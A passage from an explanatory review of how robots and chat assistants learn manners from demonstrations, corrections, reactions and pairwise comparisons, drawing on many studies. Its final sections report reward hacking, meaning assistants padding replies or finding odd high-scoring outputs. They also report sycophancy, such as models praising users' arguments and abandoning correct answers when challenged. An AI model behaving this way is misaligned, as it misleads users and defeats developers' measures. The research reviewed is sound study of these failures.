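| Closeness | 4 | 1 |
| Share of people who take it | 20% | 80% |

The program starts with a weight of 1 for each second and 0 for closeness. The weighted total is then 8 for the direct path and 10 for the detour, so the formula gives the detour a probability of only 12%. Average closeness under these weights is 0.88 × 4 + 0.12 × 1 = 3.64, compared with 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 in the recordings.

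The program changes each weight in proportion to this gap:

new weight = old weight + step size × (average in the model − average in the recordings).

With a step size of 0.5, the weight on closeness rises from 0 to 1.02, and the probability of the detour rises to 74%. If we hold the weight on time at 1, the fitting ends with a weight of about 1.13 on closeness. The direct path then has a cost of 12.5 and the detour a cost of 11.1, so the formula gives the detour a probability of 80%, which matches the observed rate.

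Under these weights, moving from half a meter to a full meter away from a person is worth about 3.4 seconds of walking. A robot that always takes the path with the lowest total penalty would therefore make this detour if it added 3 seconds, but not if it added 4. In a packed corridor where every path is close to someone, the robot can still choose the path with the lowest penalty, so it doesn't freeze as it would under a fixed minimum distance.

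There are infinitely many curved paths a person can take, so Kretzschmar and colleagues estimated the averages from samples. They also calculated a single cost for the paths of everyone in the corridor, including the robot. The robot could then predict that a pedestrian would step to one side while it moved to the other.

### Tests with people present

In one of two tests, Kretzschmar and colleagues showed ten people animations of walkers and asked whether each came from real pedestrians or a program. The participants judged 79% of the real recordings to be human, along with 68% of the learned paths and 35% of those from the social force model, a standard simulation in which pedestrians repel one another.

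Second, they ran the program on a robotic wheelchair in an office building. In one run, two people walking side by side towards the wheelchair blocked the hallway. The wheelchair began to move to one side because it predicted that they would also make room, and they passed each other without trouble. In another, a pedestrian insisted on taking the side the wheelchair had chosen, and the wheelchair gave way. These runs show that the method worked on a real machine, but the researchers did not report how the pedestrians felt about it.

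More recent work uses far more data on people walking. Wang and colleagues turned 33.8 hours of video, filmed by people strolling through cities, into 6,075 simulated scenes. A simulated robot practiced getting through each scene while the pedestrians moved as they had in the video. Its reward depended on progress, collisions and smooth movement, but not on courtesy, and it didn't have to copy the person holding the camera.

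They then tested the policy on a four-legged robot, indoors and outdoors, in five scripted encounters with people. A trial succeeded if the robot reached its goal without hitting an obstacle or coming within 0.3 meters of a person. The trained robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and a standard planner in 8 of 20. The planner often kept its course until a pedestrian was nearly in front of it, whereas the trained robot slowed down or moved aside in advance. However, 0.3 meters is a safety limit, and a robot could stay outside it and still annoy people.

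*From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a sidewalk robot to imitate 300 hours of driving by remote human operators. On about 2.8 kilometers of real sidewalks, an operator had to take over for 2% of the distance. Further training on operators' corrections reduced this to 1.2%. Here too, the main measure was an operator's view of safety, not the opinion of the people on the sidewalk.

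*Look Further* (2026) collected ratings from 42 people who met a delivery robot that behaved in one of four ways. In head-on encounters, they rated the robot significantly safer and smoother when it detected them from further away and moved aside early. One participant said this left them more space. But many barely noticed the differences, and the improvement disappeared in a residential setting where the robot could not see far. The trial tested longer-range detection, so it is not evidence for learning from demonstrations, but it suggests that how well-mannered a robot seems depends partly on how early it detects people.

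### Writing down a tacit norm: the pedestrian and the car

Inverse reinforcement learning produces weights, which are hard to discuss or transfer to another machine. Yang, Liu and colleagues (July 2026) tried to put social norms into words in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*. They had 96 adults play a computer game in which one player controlled a pedestrian and another a car, both heading towards the same crossing. Players could only speed up or slow down, and a round lasted about six seconds.

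Each player began with 50 points, lost points while changing speed and gained 50 for crossing first. After a collision, the driver's score was −100 and the pedestrian's −150. The pair therefore did best when one player gave way early and the other went through.

The researchers collected 3,456 rounds between people, sorted them by the pair's combined score, and found three principles that distinguished the good rounds from the bad ones.

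| Principle | What happens in good rounds | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome predictability | It becomes clear early who will go first | Entropy of the predicted outcome |
| Value alignment | One player claims priority and the other yields | An angle for each player, from 0° for selfish to 90° for altruistic; the two should add up to about 90° |
| Advantage awareness | The player who is closer or faster usually goes first | Starting positions, speeds and the penalties for a collision |

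For the first measure, a program predicted the probabilities of three outcomes: the pedestrian goes first, the car goes first, or they collide. The entropy of this prediction is 1.58 bits if all three are equally likely, and 0.16 bits if one has a probability of 98% and the others 1% each. The entropy fell quickly in good rounds but stayed high until late in rounds that ended in a collision.

The researchers then wrote the three principles into the instructions for five small, fast language models. Without the principles, the models coordinated badly with recorded human players. Three had a higher collision risk than people and went first no more often, one went first more often but took more risks, and one was safe but timid. With the principles, three of the models had a lower collision risk than people and went first about as often. The other two also balanced safety and going first better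 than before.

Language models were too slow to play live, so Yang and colleagues trained small networks to copy the decisions of one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Another 24 adults played against these networks, believing they were playing against people. With the three principles, the combined score of network and human was nearly four times the score with a bare description of the game, and 43% above the average for two humans.

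The comparison with the bare description is weak evidence about norms, because that version had no advice on how to behave. A better comparison is with a network copied from a model whose instructions simply put avoiding collisions first, which the three principles beat by 12%. The reported figures imply that this cautious network also beat human pairs by about 28%, so caution alone could achieve most of the advantage over people. The researchers also paid human players according to their rank, which gave them a reason to compete.

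The principles had a larger effect when a network played against a copy of itself. Networks without advantage awareness scored lower, because two identical players need some difference between them to settle who yields. Caution alone doesn't settle this, but a rule like "whoever is closer goes first" uses the players' positions to decide.

Yang and colleagues also trained networks to imitate the human players, and none matched the network that had the principles. The one trained only on the best rounds did worse than those trained on a wider range, probably because its data included no examples of players recovering from a bad start. The researchers concluded that imitating people's movements cannot recover the logic behind their coordination, but this is too strong, since they found their own principles by studying those same movements. They also compared rounds that went well with rounds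 that went badly, and a network trained only on good rounds has no such comparison to learn from.

The study is good evidence that people can write down some interaction norms after studying the behavior closely. But this norm was an easy case because both players moved along fixed lines, the designers had set the payoffs, and a score showed which rounds had gone well. There is no such score for a norm about how close to stand. The players also didn't rate the networks' manners, so they may have found a network pushy even when it earned them points.

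### Copying people in a virtual playroom

An agent can also imitate people without working out what they care about. In *behavioral cloning*, the simplest form of imitation, a program learns to predict what a person would do in each situation and then does it. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, used imitation in a virtual playroom full of toys and furniture, where one player types a request and the other carries it out. People recorded 610,608 episodes, about two years of interaction.

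The group considered training the agents on human judgments from the start, but a new agent almost never does anything worth approving. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a person has to watch about 1,000 attempts before they can praise one. An agent that already imitates people succeeds often enough for praise and blame to distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

Imitation also gives an agent habits that nobody would think to specify. In one episode, a player asked for "the object next to the magenta table", apparently meaning a red airplane. The other player found a blue keyboard beside the table and lifted that. People who get a vague request usually make a reasonable guess and carry on, and an agent can learn this habit from recordings of them.

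However, the agents did worse when they only copied actions than when they also practiced with another trained agent in the human's place. Other projects also found that imitation alone worked less well. In Wang and colleagues' simulated streets, a robot that only imitated the person filming succeeded in 55% of episodes, compared with 91% for one that learned by practicing. A small error takes an imitator somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it has no example to follow and makes a larger error.

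DeepMind's researchers turned to human judgments once the agents could imitate people. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues had people watch recordings of agents and mark the moments when an agent moved toward or away from what the player had asked for. The researchers trained a reward model on these marks and used it to improve the agents, which then did better, including in live sessions with people. Because the marks concerned progress on the request, the agents learned more about results than about manner. Developers of chat assistants also start with imitation and then use human judgments.

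### What demonstrations leave out

Many cost functions can explain the same behavior. In the corridor example, a weight of 1 for time and 1.13 for closeness gives the detour a probability of 80%, but so does a weight of 0 for time and 0.46 for closeness. The recordings are not enough to tell which weights are right, because the slower path always kept further away. If the detour took 5 extra seconds instead of 2, the first set of weights would give it a probability of 17%, while the second would still give it 80%. The maximum-entropy principle determines the probabilities for the recorded situation but not the weights behind them. Recordings from more varied corridors would help to identify the weights.

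Demonstrators are also imperfect. The formula allows for occasional lapses by giving high-cost paths a low but nonzero probability. But it doesn't correct for a bad habit that all the demonstrators share. If hospital staff regularly hurry past patients with walking frames, a robot that learns from the staff will treat this as acceptable.

A path that is safe for a person may not be safe for a robot. When Wang and colleagues had their simulated robot follow the exact path of the person filming, it hit a pedestrian in 21% of episodes. The person had presumably walked through gaps too narrow for the robot, although errors in reconstructing the scene from video may have caused some of the collisions.

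People also treat robots differently from how they treat each other. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) reports a study at two sites, each with its own robot, in which people carried blocks around while the robot moved among them. At the site with the smaller robot, people more often ignored it and reached around it, it got stuck in places where they wanted to put their blocks, and they reported more discomfort. The larger robot's size may have made people yield to it more often, but the sites differed in other ways too. Whatever the reason, a robot that has learned from recordings of people will predict that people will make way for it, and they may not. Marpally and colleagues recorded human operators steering seven kinds of robot through crowds in five countries, so their recordings show how people react to a robot. Nearly all of their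 sites were university campuses, where people may be unusually used to robots.

The last gap is the hardest to fill by recording more demonstrations. As Malle and colleagues noted, obeying a prohibition usually produces no visible behavior. An hour of video from a corridor may show nobody pushing between a doctor and a crying relative, and nobody hopping on one leg. A learner given only that video has no reason to treat the first as forbidden and the second as merely unusual.

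### Reading preferences from the state of a room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), by Rohin Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, offers a partial answer. People have usually been acting in a place long before a robot arrives, so the robot can learn about their preferences from the condition they have left the place in, even if it has never seen them do anything.

Suppose a robot enters a room that its residents have crossed ten times and finds an intact vase on the shortest path. If the residents didn't care about the vase, they might knock it over on half of their crossings, and it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten. If they did care, they would walk around it, and it would almost certainly survive. A robot that initially considered both possibilities equally likely should now be about 99.9% sure that they care, even though it never saw anyone knock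 the vase over or scold someone for doing so.

The algorithm generalizes this reasoning. For each possible reward function, it estimates what people with those preferences would probably have done in the past and how likely they would have been to leave the room as it is. It then favors the reward functions that make the present state likely. A vase in a far corner where nobody walks would be intact whether or not people cared about it, so the algorithm correctly infers nothing about their preferences from it.

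The tests used small simulated rooms, and the algorithm had to be given in advance a model of how the world works, the features that might matter and a rough estimate of how long people had been acting there. A real house also contains things that people have left in place out of laziness, such as dirty cups on a desk, and a robot might wrongly infer that its owners want them there.

The method is also poorly suited to learning manners, because it can detect only norms whose violation leaves a lasting trace, such as a broken vase. A robot that interrupts a conversation or makes a nurse step aside leaves the corridor as it was, so the only sign that it has done something wrong is how the people there react.

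## Learning from reactions and corrections: robots that work with a partner

A robot that works beside someone sees that person react all the time. The partner reaches for one ingredient before another, puts something back, or pushes the robot's arm aside. Unlike someone training a TAMER or COACH agent, a partner has other work to do. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* that expecting steady feedback from a partner is impractical and can frustrate the person. Their method learns from the partner's own work as well as from feedback.

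### Making pizza with a robot

The method, called PIE (Preference learning from Implicit and Explicit feedback), was tested on making pizza. A robot arm always fetches the ingredients and puts them in a shared workspace, and the person always adds them to the pizza or returns them. Both know which toppings the pizza needs, but the robot doesn't know how the person wants the work to go. The person may want the ingredients in a certain order, such as cheese before sauce, or no more than one, two or four of them in the workspace at once. These preferences concern manner, since the pizza gets the same toppings either way.

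Earlier methods usually learned preferences about the robot's behavior alone. PIE learns preferences about the whole collaboration, including the person's part in it. The total reward is the reward for progress on the pizza plus a preference reward,

R_pref = w · φ_R(s, a_R) + w · φ_H(s, a_H).

φ_R lists the features of the robot's action a_R in situation s, and φ_H does the same for the person's action a_H. The list w holds eight weights, six for the order of the ingredients and two for the workspace. Both terms use the same weights, so if a person puts the cheese on before the sauce, the robot can infer that it should also fetch the cheese first.

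PIE turns each piece of feedback into accepted and rejected actions.

| What happens | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The person does something | That action | Everything else the person could have done |
| The person presses the "good" button | The robot's last action | Everything else the robot could have done |
| The person presses the "bad" button | Everything else the robot could have done | The robot's last action |

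It then looks for the weights that make the accepted actions most likely, using the exponential rule that Jeon and colleagues applied to feedback in general. Suppose the weight on "cheese first" is either +1 or −1, and the robot considers both equally likely. The person has cheese and sauce at hand and adds the cheese. With reliability β set to 1, someone with the positive weight would do this 73% of the time and someone with the negative weight 27% of the time, so the robot is now 73% sure that the weight is positive. On the next pizza it has only cheese and sauce left to fetch, brings the sauce and gets a "bad". That raises the figure to 88%. With ten ingredients left to fetch, the same press would have told it much less, because it would have ruled out only one of ten. (PIE is not restricted to two values, and adjusts all eight weights together.)

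If the person had only one possible action, the formula gives that action a probability of 1 whatever the weights are, so the robot correctly learns nothing from it.

PIE uses only what the person does to the pizza, which is a narrow kind of implicit feedback. Other researchers have used gaze, facial expressions and brain signals.

### How well PIE worked

Candon and colleagues first simulated 100 collaborations of ten pizzas each, then recruited 21 people, 16 of them students. Each person made a practice pizza, then picked a preference from a set and made three more with the robot. The robot, a small tabletop model, talked to them and occasionally reminded them to use the buttons. The error below is the distance between the estimated and true weights.

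| Measure | Buttons and actions | Buttons only | Actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, simulated people | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Error, real people | 0.849 | 1.005 | 0.911 |
| Robot actions in conflict with real people's preferences | 36% | 47% | 33% |

In the simulations, combining the two kinds of feedback was clearly better than using either alone. But the simulated people judged every robot action and never pressed the wrong button. With real people, the error was about 16% lower with both kinds of feedback than with buttons only, and the differences among the three methods were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The researchers did not directly compare the methods in pairs, and they advised caution.

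Using actions alone led to slightly fewer conflicts than using both actions and button presses, so the study gives more reason to add a person's actions to button presses than to add button presses to actions. It cannot show whether people enjoyed working with a robot that adapted to them, because the robot ignored preferences during the session and the researchers estimated the weights from recordings afterwards.

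The shared weights also limit what PIE can learn. They work for preferences about the order of ingredients, where the person and the robot should follow the same rule, but many preferences about manner apply to only one of them. A cook may reach across the robot's workspace but hate the robot reaching across theirs. PIE would treat the cook's reaching as approval of reaching in general.

### Learning from a push

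People can also correct a robot by pushing its arm. Most robots that allow this give way like a spring and return to their planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to push again next time. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, argued that a deliberate push is evidence that the robot has the wrong reward function. Their robot learns from it in four steps:

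1. It plans the path that scores highest under its current weights.
2. When someone pushes the arm, it bends the planned path smoothly towards the push, keeping the start and end where they were. It treats the result as the path the person wanted.
3. It compares the features of the two paths and changes the weights:

   new weights = old weights + step size × (features of corrected path − features of planned path).

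4. It plans the rest of the movement again with the new weights.

Suppose a robot arm is carrying coffee past someone at a table. Its reward function has two features, height above the table and distance from the person, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The person pushes the arm away, and it also sinks a little.

| | Height | Distance from person |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Corrected path | 0.7 | 0.6 |
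| Difference | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Old weight | 0 | 0.2 |
| New weight, with a step size of 1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

If the corrected path also loses 0.1 points for being longer, it scores 0.02 under the old weights, compared with 0.06 for the planned path. Under the new weights, the corrected path scores 0.13 and the planned path 0.07. The robot will now keep further away without another push, including when it passes the same person later in the movement.

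The robot has also learned to prefer low paths, which the person never asked for. Moving one part of a robot arm usually moves others, so Losey and colleagues tried a second rule that updates only the feature that changed most. In the example, the weight on distance would rise to 0.5 and the weight on height would stay at 0.

In a study of the two rules with 12 people, updating one feature at a time produced more accurate weights when both the angle of a cup and its height above the table needed correcting. When only the height was wrong, overall accuracy was about the same. The one-feature rule did better on the angle, which should have stayed as it was, but worse on the height, which people were trying to teach.

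An earlier study with ten people compared a robot that learned from pushes with one that had the usual springy response. On a seven-point scale, participants gave the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and the other robot 1.7. They also pushed the learning robot less hard and for less time. They did not find it more predictable, and one said that after a hard push it would "seem to fall into another mode". The comparison was weak because the other robot ignored every correction, and the researchers had told participants which path to teach. The study shows that people can convey a preference by pushing, but not that the robot would discover people's own preferences.

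### Combining corrections with other feedback

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2024), the robot starts without a list of features. A neural network learns to score the robot's positions from three kinds of input. The person can guide the arm through the whole task, correct part of a movement, or say which of two movements is better.

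The network learns by comparison, so the program makes copies of the corrected path with slight, smooth random bends. It trains the network to score the person's version above these copies and above the robot's original movement. Demonstrations work the same way. When the person chooses between two movements, the network learns only that the chosen one is better, because the person may have disliked both.

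Mehta and Losey had 15 people teach a robot arm one of three tasks, such as reaching a goal while staying away from the user. Each person taught the same task with the new method and three others, giving six inputs each time. On the task of staying away from the user, the new method came closer to the ideal path than all three alternatives. On the other two tasks, it clearly beat two of them. Participants also rated it the best learner, but they didn't find it easier to teach. Two of the alternatives took about five minutes longer to train, which may have affected how willing people were to use them again.

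These methods learn from how a person corrects the robot, but when the person steps in is also informative. If someone lets an arm come closer for three seconds and then grabs it, the movement probably became steadily less acceptable over those three seconds. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) turned this timing into comparisons. Their program treats each moment before an intervention as worse than the one before it, and the corrected movement as better than what the robot would have done next.

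The test used 876 corrections by 120 people who had supervised a robot arm picking up and placing objects. Models trained on the run-up to a correction were better at predicting when a person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds in tuning runs, compared with 1.18 seconds for models trained on the corrected movements. The corrected movements were especially useful for working out where the person wanted the object to go. A model that used both did well at both tasks, including with people whose corrections it had not been trained on.

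A robot that could predict a correction might slow down or back off before anyone had to touch it. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used their model to control a robot. Every movement in their data ended in a correction, so the results don't show how often the model would predict one when the person was content.

### Corrections credited to the wrong feature

A robot can learn the wrong preference from a push even when the person makes the push perfectly. Suppose the person at the table pushes the arm away because it blocks their view of a colleague. The robot's only features are height and distance from people, so it learns to stay further away. It may then stop too far away to hand over the coffee, and the person will have to push it again the next time it blocks the view from a distance.

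*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) explains why tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this. A robot that assigns a probability to every possible set of weights still assumes that one of those sets is right.

Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to estimate β, which measures how reliably a person's choices fit the reward function, along with the weights. If the robot has a suitable feature, some set of weights will make the push look sensible, and β comes out high. If every set of weights makes the push look like wasted effort, β comes out low and the robot should learn little from it. The method fails when a wrong feature happens to fit. For example, pushing the arm out of the line of sight also increases its distance from the person, so distance explains the push quite well. Bobu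 and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect it to matter more as robots get more features. Only further corrections in varied situations would show that no single explanation fits them all.

Detecting the problem also doesn't give the person what they wanted. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) has the robot ask the person to teach it the missing feature. The person moves the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from above a laptop to well away from it. A neural network learns to compute a number that decreases along each of these movements, and the robot adds this number to its reward function as a new feature. In tests with a real arm and in a simulated user study, this method needed less data than learning a whole reward function from demonstrations and generalized better to new situations.

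Mehta and Losey later compared this method with their own network and with a learner restricted to a fixed list of features, using ten simulated people and a real robot arm. When the robot started with only one feature, the distance to its goal, the fixed learner interpreted every push as information about the goal, and the network did better than both other methods at keeping a cup upright and avoiding a laptop. When the robot started with all the right features, the network was no better than the others and sometimes worse. A good list of features therefore helps, but a designer can seldom know that it is complete.

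A person cannot teach a robot some preferences by moving its arm. If a cup stands next to a laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the person instead moves the objects while the robot repeats the same motion. None of the four models tested could learn from arm movements that only the laptop mattered. When the researchers moved the laptop, one model learned this and the others failed or avoided too wide an area. Ngui and colleagues produced all the training examples themselves, so nobody knows yet whether ordinary users would think to move the objects. The method also suits preferences about objects better than preferences about manner, because someone who wants the robot to ask first has no object to move.

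In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot looked for features that its demonstrations had covered poorly, named them in plain language and asked for demonstrations that would fill the gap. It recovered the intended reward better than a robot that asked at random, both in simulation and when people taught a real arm. However, the robot can name only features it already has.

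### What reactions are worth

Bıyık notes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that easy forms of feedback such as ratings and comparisons convey little each time, so a robot may need many more rounds of feedback than it would need demonstrations. This matters less when the robot learns from a partner's reactions during a task the person is doing anyway, such as making a pizza, because reacting takes no extra effort.

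Reactions are hard to interpret. Some people's actions follow their preferences more closely than others', so PIE used the practice pizza to estimate each participant's reliability. In its simulations, a robot that misjudged this reliability learned less accurate weights. A reaction may also have nothing to do with the robot or a preference. A person might put the mushrooms back because the phone rang. Random events like this tend to average out over many pizzas, but regular influences don't. If someone always adds the cheese first because it is nearest, PIE will infer a preference for cheese first, since it has no feature for what is within reach. The missing-feature problem therefore affects reactions as well as pushes, and a robot that relies on reactions is less likely to notice it because the person isn't trying to communicate with the robot.

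A push takes effort and comes only after the robot has started to do something wrong, but it is at least a response to the robot. But Wang and Fitzgerald note that whether people step in doesn't always match whether the robot is succeeding. Bıyık criticizes methods that treat every intervention as the same penalty, because they discard what the person did next.

A robot should rely less on reactions when a wrong guess could do more harm. If it fetches the cheese too early, the person loses a few seconds and can press a button. Before moving fast near someone's hands, it needs better evidence than that person's own fast pace.

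## Learning from comparisons: how chat assistants acquire their manner

A chat assistant's manner is mostly in its wording: how warm it sounds, how long it talks, how much it hedges and whether it asks a question before answering. Developers shape much of this by showing people two replies to the same message and asking which is better. People don't have to explain their choice or use a rating scale. Yu and colleagues found that people use rating scales inconsistently.

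The method began with simulated robots and video games. In 2017 a team including Paul Christiano, who had proposed approval-directed agents, asked people to compare short clips of an agent's behavior. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of 2022 applied the method to a language model that follows written instructions. Anthropic used it the same year to train an assistant to be helpful and harmless, and published many of the comparisons in a dataset called HH-RLHF. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for the method.

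### From pairs of replies to a habit

Before using any comparisons, developers train a language model to imitate good example replies, as *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) explains. This learning from demonstrations is the first of four steps, and gives the assistant an initial version of its manner.

1. **Collect pairs.** A person reads a message and two replies, and picks one.
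2. **Fit a reward model.** Developers train a second model to give each reply a score, so that the replies people picked tend to score higher.
3. **Train the assistant.** The assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely.

The second step uses the formula

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. It is the exponential rule that Jeon and colleagues applied to feedback in general, with the reliability β set to 1.

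Suppose a user whose train was canceled asks how to get a refund. Two replies list the same correct steps, but one begins with "I'm sorry about your train." If 64 out of 100 people pick the warmer reply, the formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.58. Only the gap affects the predicted split, so adding 10 points to both scores changes nothing. In practice, a pair often gets a single judgment, so the reward model has to learn the value of warmth from many different pairs.

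The third step needs a limit. The reward model is only an estimate, and an assistant that does nothing but raise its score may find strange replies that score well and that nobody likes. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in a way its designers did not intend. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant drifts away from the model it started as. If k is the weight of the penalty, the best compromise for any two replies is

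new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / k).

Suppose the assistant originally wrote the warmer reply half the time. With k set to 1, it will write that reply 64% of the time, matching the share of people who liked it, and with k set to 0.1, 99.7% of the time. A mild preference among the people comparing replies can therefore become something the assistant does almost every time, and the 36 people who wanted the steps without the sympathy will hardly ever get that reply.

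### Lists, confidence and jokes

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for the features that people reward, without choosing candidate features in advance. They used a small neural network to find the most common differences between the two replies in each pair, across seven datasets of comparisons. A language model then described each difference in words, for example "uses emojis", and the researchers estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being picked. Only four features applied to a pair on average, yet predicting people's choices from these features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

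| Who compared the replies | Feature of the reply | Change in its chance of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Visitors to a public website (Chatbot Arena) | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| | Refuses the request | −31 |
| People asked to discuss values and contentious topics (PRISM) | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
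| | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| People in five countries (Community Alignment) | Is optimistic and omits criticism | +12 |
| | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Reddit users | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

People preferred direct answers and visible structure in nearly every dataset, but most other preferences varied between datasets. Jokes made a reply more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, and less likely in HH-RLHF and PRISM. Many developers mix several datasets, so they may be training assistants on contradictory preferences about tone.

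Movva and colleagues held the number of words constant because earlier research had established that people in many datasets prefer longer replies. Their figures therefore don't measure the preference for length, but they do show that lists and headings win votes even without extra words. The preference for length is especially easy to exploit, because an assistant can pad its answer to any question. People may pick a longer reply because it contains more of what they need, but a reward model that learns "longer is better" will also reward padding.

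The crowdworkers may have disliked hedging because it often meant the assistant hadn't answered, but a model trained on their choices could similarly learn to avoid expressing uncertainty even when it is warranted. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability cut a reply's chance of being chosen by 34 points. Most of the participants were politically centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest they objected because sustainability was irrelevant to the question. A reward model might instead learn that people dislike the subject.

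These are correlations, and Movva and colleagues do not claim that each feature caused people's choices, but developers can still act on them. Many of the refusals that Chatbot Arena's visitors voted against were proper responses to harmful requests. When the researchers swapped the winner and loser in 1,000 pairs containing such refusals, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its other abilities stayed about the same. Once developers identify an unwanted pattern in the data, they may need relatively few changes to correct it.

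### Agreement as a winning feature

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy or their interests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

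To find out whether people's comparisons favor replies that agree with the user, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used these features to predict which reply people chose. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. More truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen.

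No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but the third step of training can magnify even an effect this small. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. If nothing else in the reward counteracted that gap, an assistant that agreed with users half the time would agree 92% of the time after training with k set to 0.1. In practice, the reward for truthfulness often does counteract it, so the outcome depends on which is stronger in a given case.

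Sharma and colleagues tested such cases with 266 common misconceptions. For each, they prepared a persuasive reply that agreed with the user, a short correction, and a correction with an explanation. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so their errors came from not always being able to tell which reply was right, rather than from flattery.

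Agreeing with a user can also be correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study of three datasets, separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement by using a language model to assess whether the user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. The model's classifications of inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92% of the time.

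| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred reply agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for replies that agreed with valid claims, as a good assistant should. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that people teach assistants to flatter them.

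People's preference for agreeable replies varies between datasets. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or personal relationships, visitors to Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, a wider margin than for valid factual claims. In Community Alignment, the margin was −2 points. Chatbot Arena visitors were voting for whichever reply they liked, while Community Alignment's designers set out to study diverse values. So how a developer recruits people and words the question affects how sycophantic the resulting assistant will be.

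### Agreement learned before the comparisons

Comparisons may also get blame that belongs to the training before them. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed this up with three small language models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They gave every copy three tests. In the first, a user disputes a correct answer. In the second, a user states an opinion and asks for the model's. The third asks for personal advice and checks whether the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. These are averages over the three models:

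| Test | Before imitation | After imitating example replies | After comparisons | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Echoes the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

The models already flattered users in 47% of their advice before they were trained to imitate example replies, and nearly all of the later increase came from that training. Training on comparisons raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The four datasets that most strongly activated a pattern linked to sycophancy inside each model were also all collections of example replies.

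The result may not hold for the largest commercial assistants, whose training is secret. It also doesn't rule out that comparisons are partly responsible for sycophancy. Developers often use existing assistants to write example replies, so some examples may reflect a manner that an earlier assistant learned from comparisons. Sharma and colleagues also point out that training with a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have removed it. On this evidence, people's choices seem to preserve a habit that the assistant has mostly picked up already.

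### How sycophantic assistants are now

Current assistants still tend to side with their users. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, described 30 decisions to 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading ones of September 2026, and mentioned which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more reasons for the user's choice than against it, and there was no significant trend since 2024. However, the Russian science journalist Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that Stanford researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models over the years and found that agreeing with users was one of three that had grown worse. The choice of measure may explain the difference, since giving extra reasons for someone's choice is a milder fault than endorsing a false claim.

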